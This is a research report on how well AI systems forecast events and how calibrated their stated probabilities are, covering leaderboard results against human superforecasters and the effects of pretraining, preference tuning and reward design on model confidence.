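Live questions avoid all of these problems, but a live leaderboard can still favour overconfidence. In a September 2024 contest with many questions about US politics in 2025, an honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had about even odds of an excellent score or a terrible one. If enough forecasters enter, the top one is likely to be someone who gambled like this and got lucky.

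### Are the best systems as good as the best humans?

The best-known live benchmark is ForecastBench. Each round has 250 market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. Epoch AI explains that scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 corresponding to an uninformed guess.

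In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final forecast. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

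"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and couldn't reject it. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. With a small sample, such a test can fail to detect a sizable difference in accuracy.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, FutureEval. It selects the ten best bots on one set of questions and compares their combined forecasts with those of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") on another set. Since the choice of bots doesn't depend on the questions that decide the contest, luck in the first set doesn't count in the second (except to the extent that the same events drive both). The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. On a yes/no question,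 the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. This is the difference between the two log scores, multiplied by 100. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the summer score from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the typical difference between the probabilities that bots and Pros gave to what happened. It is only a rough guide, because some of the questions ask for numerical quantities.

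| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability compared with Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

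The summer interval is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935. It includes the possibility that the bots are several points better or worse than the Pros, so the move from −1.25 to −0.26 is little evidence of a real change. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be noise.

Individual bots have also gained on the Pros. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts.

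### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to the ForecastBench claim in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which tend to do better. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats and says its statistical extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but a general news search in early December found no results from it.

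Much of this objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season and can talk to each other. Good Judgment's reply in July cited Metaculus's report that Pros had won every season by a large margin. That was true of the results published by then, but the spring results, released in September, show a much smaller gap. The Pros aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters, though, and a FutureEval season covers only events a few months away.

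Copying is a more serious worry for ForecastBench. Its market questions come with a recent market price, so a model can get a good score by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

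In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data, Dominus (2026) calculated that a model would earn 70.9 points on market questions by repeating the price in the prompt. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they typically scored 68.1, which is less than they would have earned by copying it exactly.

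Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. This comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and the price in the prompt was ten days older. But even compared with the older price, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying that price would have.

Only two entries, the disputed Cassi and superforecaster entries, did significantly better than the market when tested on their own. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Even copying the newer price would have earned only 72.3, so copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one wrote that the current price seemed about right. Both probably started from the price and improved on it. The evidence isn't strong, because only 57 of the market questions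 that the superforecasters answered have settled, and neither result remains significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand.

The third objection is that the winners aren't single models. ForecastBench entrants can use search tools, combine several models, train their own (a later section covers training on outcomes), or correct the final number statistically, as the AIA Forecaster does. A system's good record therefore doesn't show that the model inside it states good probabilities. This hardly matters to someone buying a forecast, but it is important for the rest of this report. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. Metaculus entered its own simple bots in the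 spring FutureEval season, all using the same standard prompt with a news search. The best of them, which used GPT-5.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025) at high reasoning effort, finished 18th of 173.

### What parity implies about calibration

A close contest on the log score puts some limit on how badly calibrated the bots can be. Suppose the bot team had the same information as the Pros but exaggerated it, saying 90% whenever the right probability was 80%. From the formula for the expected log score, this would cost

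0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

per question, or 4.4 points on the FutureEval scale. The spring gap was only 1.25 points. Overconfidence of this size is possible only if the bots had better information than the Pros, the Pros had a similar fault, or the bots had some luck. The bot team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts, which removes many individual extremes. A single bot could be considerably more overconfident than the team.

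### Stated confidence in models without search

The most detailed figures for individual models come from KalshiBench, a backtest from December 2025. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models without search access 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The questions settled in October and November 2025. Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident, with an ECE ranging from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and that reasoning at length seems to make calibration worse.

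The 0.395 is probably an artefact of the prompt, which asked for an answer of "yes" or "no" and then a number from 0 to 100 for the confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. The scoring treated that number as the chance of "yes". A correct "no" with 90% confidence therefore received a Brier penalty of 0.81 instead of 0.01. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B often did the same. Claude mostly followed the instruction, which accounts for some of its lead.

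Nel also compares how often each model's answer was right with its average confidence, counting a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". These figures are valid under either reading.

| Model | Answers right | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
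| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five gaps are in the direction of overconfidence. With 300 independent questions, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so Claude's gap could just about be luck, but the other four are too large for that. On these figures, GPT-5.2 is still much more overconfident than Claude, with a gap about three times as large, but it is no longer the worst of the five.

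The last column is the most worrying, because these models were wrong on between one in seven and one in three of the answers they gave with over 90% confidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on fewer than one in ten. Claude was overconfident at both ends of the scale. It gave 36 events a probability above 80%, with an average of 91%, and 25 of them happened (69%). It gave 68 events a probability below 20%, with an average of 10%, and 13 of them happened (19%).

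These models are about a year old, and they had to forecast events of October and November 2025 without any news. Their results therefore don't describe a current model that can search. The table does show that the models didn't lower their confidence enough to account for what they couldn't know.

### The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another

Figures for 2026 models come mostly from narrower subjects. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on three types of question about developments in science. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where its mean confidence and accuracy were both 72% and its ECE was 0.014. On yes/no questions, its mean confidence was 71%, but only 51% of its answers were right. On questions about when something would happen,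 its mean confidence was 53% and its mean score was 24%.

The model was almost equally confident on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, although it was much more accurate on multiple choice. Perhaps it has a habitual level of confidence that happens to suit multiple choice. GPT-5.4, a newer model, was also relatively well calibrated on multiple choice and overconfident on other questions. On yes/no questions, GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes". It was right on 64% of those where the outcome was yes and 40% of those where it was no, or half of them overall. Since about 43% of the outcomes were yes, answering "no" every time would have done better. The older GPT-4o leaned strongly towards "no", so developers can't assume that a correction for one model will work for the next.

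*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested models' forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials, the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval, would be completed. About 75% were. Every model's average forecast was too low, ranging from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. The models were too pessimistic about the trials, which is different from being overconfident or underconfident. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini still had good Brier scores, between 0.101 and 0.130, compared with 0.193 for forecasting the base rate. The paper is an audit for leakage, so these scores may partly reflect outcomes the models remembered.

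DeepSeek's model, by contrast, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than always forecasting the base rate would have scored. When the researchers asked for forecasts on the same 150 trials six times, it gave both 0% and 100% for 21% of them, so those probabilities can't have reflected what it knew about those trials. The other models' forecasts typically varied by about two percentage points.

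Models can also be badly overconfident about their own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for the probability that it would solve each of a set of open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. On 87 problems, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. The forecasts still gave some indication of which problems were easier. The model solved three of the eight problems to which it gave 80–89%, but only two of the 42 to which it gave 50–59%. Someone could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the chance of solving them.

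Calibration on quiz questions provides little evidence of calibration on future events. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on four-option questions with known answers. It found a smoothed calibration error, which is similar to ECE but doesn't need bins, of 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can do well on such a test by recognising which facts it has learned, but to forecast an event, it also has to estimate how uncertain the outcome remains given all the information it has.

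### Search, reasoning, time and topic

Models seem better calibrated when they have current information. In Prophet Arena, a live benchmark, every model receives the same news summaries and market prices before it forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested models on 1,367 events that had settled by October 2025 and describe their calibration errors as small, in contrast to KalshiBench's findings from about the same time. But the models could have got some of this calibration from the market prices, since a model that copies a well-calibrated price is itself well calibrated.

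Prophet Arena's format may also help models' calibration. Its events contain an average of 53 yes/no markets each, such as one for every team that could win a championship. Most of those outcomes won't happen, and it is easy to be calibrated on long shots. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, where assigning each a 1% chance of becoming pope produces perfect calibration without any knowledge of the Church.

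FutureEval offers a better-controlled comparison, but it measures forecasting skill rather than calibration. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven search set-ups, including one with no search. A bot that used the news service AskNews scored higher than the one without search, but their confidence intervals overlapped. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may make better use of search results.

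In spring, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight comparisons. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The score is based on the log score, so severe overconfidence would have lowered it. Extra reasoning could still have made the models somewhat more overconfident if it also improved their forecasts enough in other ways to compensate. Checking this would require reliability data published separately for each pair. Nel claims that more reasoning harms calibration, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because it compares different companies' models and the worst figure for a reasoning model comes from the flawed scoring.

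**Time to the event.** Yang and colleagues found that models were slower than markets to absorb new information as an event approached. They also cite two earlier studies in which models' accuracy declined over time, even when the models could look up news. These findings concern accuracy and don't show whether events given an 80% probability happen as often when the forecast is made a year ahead as when it is made a week ahead. FutureEval and KalshiBench can't measure the calibration of long-range forecasts, because their questions settle within months or weeks.

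Raw scores by topic are misleading because the share of questions with the answer "yes" varies by topic. Among the larger categories in KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had its best Brier score (lower is better) on elections, at 0.172. But only 21% of those questions had the answer "yes", and always forecasting 21% would have scored 0.165. On sports, Claude scored 0.193, better than the 0.227 from always forecasting that category's base rate. It did worst on "mentions", bets on whether someone will say a particular word, scoring 0.357 compared with 0.233 for the base rate. Of these three results, only the one for sports deserves much weight, because it covers 83 questions, compared with 24 for elections and 19 for mentions.

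Alexander says models' good results may not carry over to two kinds of questions. The first is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year ago, and models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and are working on a new benchmark.

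The second is the progress of AI, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One 5% event happening isn't much evidence of miscalibration, but a series of errors in the same direction is. The outcomes of forecasts about AI also share many causes, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will be wrong on most of them at once.

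## What do pretraining and preference tuning do to a model's probabilities?

The overconfident models in KalshiBench had all been through several rounds of training. To find out which round causes the overconfidence, researchers compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the version its developer later tuned to follow instructions. Base models are usually well calibrated on factual questions, but tuned models usually aren't. For outcomes that nobody could be sure of, the closest comparison so far shows errors in both, often in opposite directions.

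### Why next-word training favours calibration

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the preceding text. Its loss is −ln of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, which is the log score with the sign reversed. Because the log score is strictly proper, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal how often each token follows that kind of text.

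Suppose a model gives its favourite answer to trivia questions a probability of 70%, and is right 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut its average loss by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

per question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a short proof. Take the group of all responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

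(model's probability for the group) − (group's share of the training text)

If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to learn such rescalings should therefore finish pretraining with a small gap. The proof covers one threshold at a time, so its guarantee is weaker than a low ECE.

Most answers are longer than one token, and the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore group answers by meaning and treat the total probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no remapping of its confidence levels, such as turning every 70% into 60%, would lower its loss. To apply this to real models, they assume that pretraining already makes such easy improvements.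 But making "Paris" less likely means adjusting probabilities from the first token onwards, so the model must also be able to predict fairly well what it will answer before it starts writing, which a model that reasons at length before answering usually can't do.

More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with 50 sampled answers to each question, largely supported this. Nearly all base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the samples.

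### What the loss doesn't cover

None of this applies to stated probabilities. When an article in the training text says that a party has a 70% chance of winning, the loss depends on whether the model predicted the number "70", not on who won. A model therefore gets a lower loss by reproducing pundits' overconfidence than by correcting it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares two ways of getting probabilities from the base versions of six recent open models. The researchers used MMLU, the general knowledge test, and showed each model the four answers to a question one at a time. The ECE averaged 0.10 when they asked whether the answer was correct and took the token probability of "true", and 0.39 when they asked the model to write a percentage.

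A low loss on the training text also doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar questions. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Both accuracy and calibration became much worse, because the model was biased against choosing that option. They also trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When the model was trained only on trivia, its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but its Brier score on story completion was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training lowered that score to 0.108.

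Forecasting questions are unfamiliar almost by definition, since the training text contains no outcomes from after it was collected.

### The early before-and-after comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when each option had a letter, so that the answer was a single token. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. In a quick extra experiment, they also tested a preference-tuned model, which looked very badly calibrated. They largely corrected this on three different tests by dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 each time and converting the results back into probabilities. With two options, this turns 97% into 80%.

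OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous by plotting the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D, on a subset of MMLU, against how often that option was right. The points lie close to the diagonal for the pretrained model but not for the post-trained one, and the report says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Post-training included both supervised and preference tuning, so the plots can't show which of them worsened calibration.

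In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five tuned models to state their confidence, and compared this with the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the ECE on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 science questions. For the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the guess it rated most likely.

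| Model | Share of ten samples (trivia / science) | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.256 | 0.068 / 0.234 | 0.054 / 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.219 | 0.024 / 0.201 | 0.041 / 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.216 | 0.049 / 0.265 | 0.075 / 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.181 | 0.072 / 0.204 | 0.072 / 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.266 | 0.071 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.105 |

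Tuned models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their sampling frequencies. With one guess, this held for all five models on trivia but only three on science, and most of the gain on science came from making the model consider alternatives. People often cite this result as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated after preference tuning, but the table has no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

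All three studies tested factual answers, and the same distortion would do more harm to forecasts. If tuning raised the odds to the power of 2.5, the reverse of Kadavath and colleagues' correction, a calibrated 99% would become 99.999%, adding only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, while a calibrated 80% would become 97%, adding 0.03. Well-founded forecasts of uncertain events are more often closer to 80% than to 99%.

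### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Token probabilities are less well calibrated after tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.06 for six base models on MMLU and 0.19 for the tuned versions. It rose to 0.22 when they added the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points in total, but the Brier score got worse for all six models. The increase in ECE varied a lot, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma was wrong on 42% of the questions, so to have an ECE that high it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer.

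Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results for stated confidence seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues. In the tuned models with the chat template, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.29 for the token probability of "true". The difference in design probably explains much of this. Tian and colleagues asked each model about an answer it had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, three quarters of which were wrong. A model that gave 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65 on their test. Giving high percentages to every option could also affect forecasts if someone asks about each candidate in an election separately.

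The model's stated confidence was also 18 points higher on average when the chat log presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version was. If rewording a question changes the answer, high confidence under one wording is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

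Newer papers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, but calibration worsened after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that supervised tuning alone makes several models overconfident on MMLU.

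The two results are compatible. Supervised tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller dataset, which typically has one example answer per request. The model can lower the loss by becoming almost certain of those answers, and that certainty can carry over to questions where it isn't justified. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for other tokens, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, which supports this explanation.

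None of these before-and-after comparisons covers a current frontier model. Outsiders would need the base version, which the leading companies generally don't publish.

### Outcomes that the facts don't determine

The closest evidence on uncertain outcomes comes from Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024). They gave models ten facts about a person from the 2018 US census survey, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. People with the same ten facts have different incomes, so even a perfect model would often have to give a probability like 40% or 70%.

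They tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on data about 160,000 people. They measured each model's probabilities in two ways, by reading the token probabilities when it chose between "above" and "below" and by having it state the probability as a number. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Token probability, base | Token probability, tuned | Stated number, base | Stated number, tuned |
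|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in six of the eight pairs. But the base models weren't well calibrated either, unlike on quizzes. Their probabilities clustered around 50%, which made them underconfident, while the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B went from 7 points of underconfidence to 22 points of overconfidence. Tuning made it more confident but no better at telling high earners from low earners.

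Cruz and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added further facts two at a time. Both versions gave less confident answers when they had fewer facts. But the standard deviation of their probabilities stayed at or below 0.06 for the base model and at or above 0.16 for the tuned model. The tuned model therefore made large distinctions between people even when the evidence could hardly support any.

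On the income task, tuning improved the calibration of stated numbers in four pairs of base and tuned models and worsened it in the other four. The average ECE hardly changed (0.205 before tuning and 0.21 after), so Cruz and colleagues' conclusion that tuning generally improves the calibration of stated numbers looks too generous for this task. In seven of the eight pairs, though, the tuned model's stated numbers were better calibrated than its token probabilities. GPT-4o mini, for which no base version was available, had an ECE of 0.24 with token probabilities and 0.05 with stated numbers.

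Calibration also differed between groups of people. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 points lower, on average, than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income.

The survey task differs from forecasting because the incomes were several years old and the models received a fixed list of facts, whereas a forecaster has to decide which facts matter. The models were also from 2024 or earlier and answered without searching or reasoning. Still, the study is good evidence that calibration on quizzes, for base models in particular, doesn't extend to outcomes that involve chance.

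### A coin that lands heads 85% of the time

GPT-4o picked the same option every time when told to follow a 70/30 split, and it also fails to choose evenly between equally likely options. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a coin flip 200 times, it said heads 85% of the time. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. From 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it switched to 37 in about half.

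Base models were generally better than tuned ones at imitating coin flips. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced one side of a fair coin about 55% of the time, and the tuned version about 91%. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 61% and 84%. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the same side every time. However, the tuned Llama was better than its base version at imitating a 70/30 coin. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that base models also generally did better than tuned ones at matching a loaded die after seeing example rolls.

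Jang and colleagues also tried a task in which the prompt didn't give the probabilities. They took 100 questions from US opinion surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one in the role of 100 different people. Then they asked it, in a single call, to estimate how the public had answered. To match the real survey, 46% of the role-played answers would have to change, compared with 22% for the estimate. The model's stated probabilities therefore contained information that its samples didn't.

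For forecasting, this is a reason not to ask a tuned model for "yes" or "no" many times and count the answers.

### Testing the explanations

One explanation is that preference tuning rewards confident wording. An algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) typically trains the language model to score well with a reward model, which stands in for human raters. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to pairs of identical responses, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the response with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models trained with PPO or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also stated high confidence much more often than their supervised versions did.

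Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 8B model trained with it had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than after ordinary PPO. This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, but it can't be the whole explanation. The ordinary PPO run used no prompts that asked for a confidence score, so the reward model presumably had few scores to reward, yet the model's stated confidence still became less well calibrated. Perhaps a reward for an assured tone carried over to the numbers. Leng and colleagues also tested reward models rather than human raters, and they added confidence to answers, which doesn't show whether a reward model prefers "90% chance of rain" to "60% chance of rain".

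The second explanation is that optimisation concentrates probability on a few answers, whatever their wording. Preference tuning typically maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the starting model. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and A's reward is higher by 2β. Tuning raises the odds on A from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, so its probability becomes 92%. The formula doesn't depend on how often A is right. If rewards increase linearly with the logarithm of the old probability, tuning raises all the probabilities to a power and rescales them. This fits the finding that a single temperature correction of 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration.

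A similar correction helped less in Tian and colleagues' data, where it lowered the ECE of GPT-4's sampling frequencies on science questions only from 0.219 to 0.165. But that was a weak test, because they estimated the probabilities from ten samples, and an answer that appears in all ten stays at 100% under any such correction.

A model's probabilities can also become concentrated without training on a reward. Jang and colleagues measured how far samples from OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, were from five target distributions. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning accounts for about two fifths of the increase. A Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, sampled about as well as the original base model,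 so more training doesn't have this effect by itself.

The two explanations seem to apply to different kinds of probability. Concentrating probability on one response directly distorts token probabilities and samples. It distorts a stated probability only if the favoured response contains the wrong number, and a model that writes "60%" every time may be well calibrated. Stated probabilities become too extreme only if something favours extreme numbers, as Leng and colleagues' reward models did. This difference would help explain why tuning usually harmed token probabilities in the income study but had no consistent effect on stated ones.

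A third explanation is that many tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting doubt whenever there's any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a mistake. An answer with confidence c then has an expected score of c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue more broadly that calibration deteriorates because developers optimise what they measure and generally don't measure calibration.

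Kalai and colleagues base their case on this argument and a survey of benchmarks, not on a training experiment. The argument explains why a model would guess a stranger's birthday, but not why it would claim to be 99% sure, since "60% sure" and "99% sure" get the same score. It also applies less directly to forecasting, where a probability already expresses doubt. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness grades answers the same way. The final stage of OLMo 2's training used this kind of reward. Of the three stages after pretraining, it added the least to the sampling error.

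## Which rewards make an honest probability the best answer?

The usual way to train a model to reason is with a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whatever confidence it states.

This reward neither favours high confidence nor corrects it, and most models start out overconfident. Confidence can also rise as a side effect. If a model tends to give higher probabilities with its right answers than with its wrong ones, an update that makes the right responses more likely also makes high probabilities more likely, including on questions where they aren't justified.

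When the forecast is itself a "yes" or "no", a correctness-only reward does push the model towards certainty, as with calls of the 70/30 coin. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model says "yes" in a share s of its responses. Its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This increases linearly with s, so the best policy is to say "yes" every time, which earns 0.60. Saying "yes" 60% of the time earns only 0.52. Always saying "yes" is also the best policy for any other event with a chance above 50%. A fully trained model would therefore say "yes" as consistently to a 51% event as to a 99% one, and you couldn't tell the two apart from its token probabilities or from how often it says "yes".

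### What correctness-only training does in practice

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. On a test with all the paragraphs in place, rewarding only correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37.

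The ECE fell only because more of the answers were right. The model had become even more confident, with almost all its confidences between 90% and 100%. On six unfamiliar tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Damani and colleagues asked this model for its confidence only after training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for models that give an answer and a confidence together. The correctness-only reward generally left models more overconfident than the seven alternatives under which a model does best by reporting its honest confidence.

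A January 2026 Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, looked at token probabilities instead. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, either to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge or to judge whether a message was safe, using 500 examples for each task. They gave one version of each model supervised fine-tuning on the right labels and trained another by reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward. The reinforcement learning used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

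The table shows accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three model sizes. The last column is for a modified version of GRPO.

| Test | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 75% / 0.23 | 76% / 0.07 | 80% / 0.19 | 78% / 0.13 |
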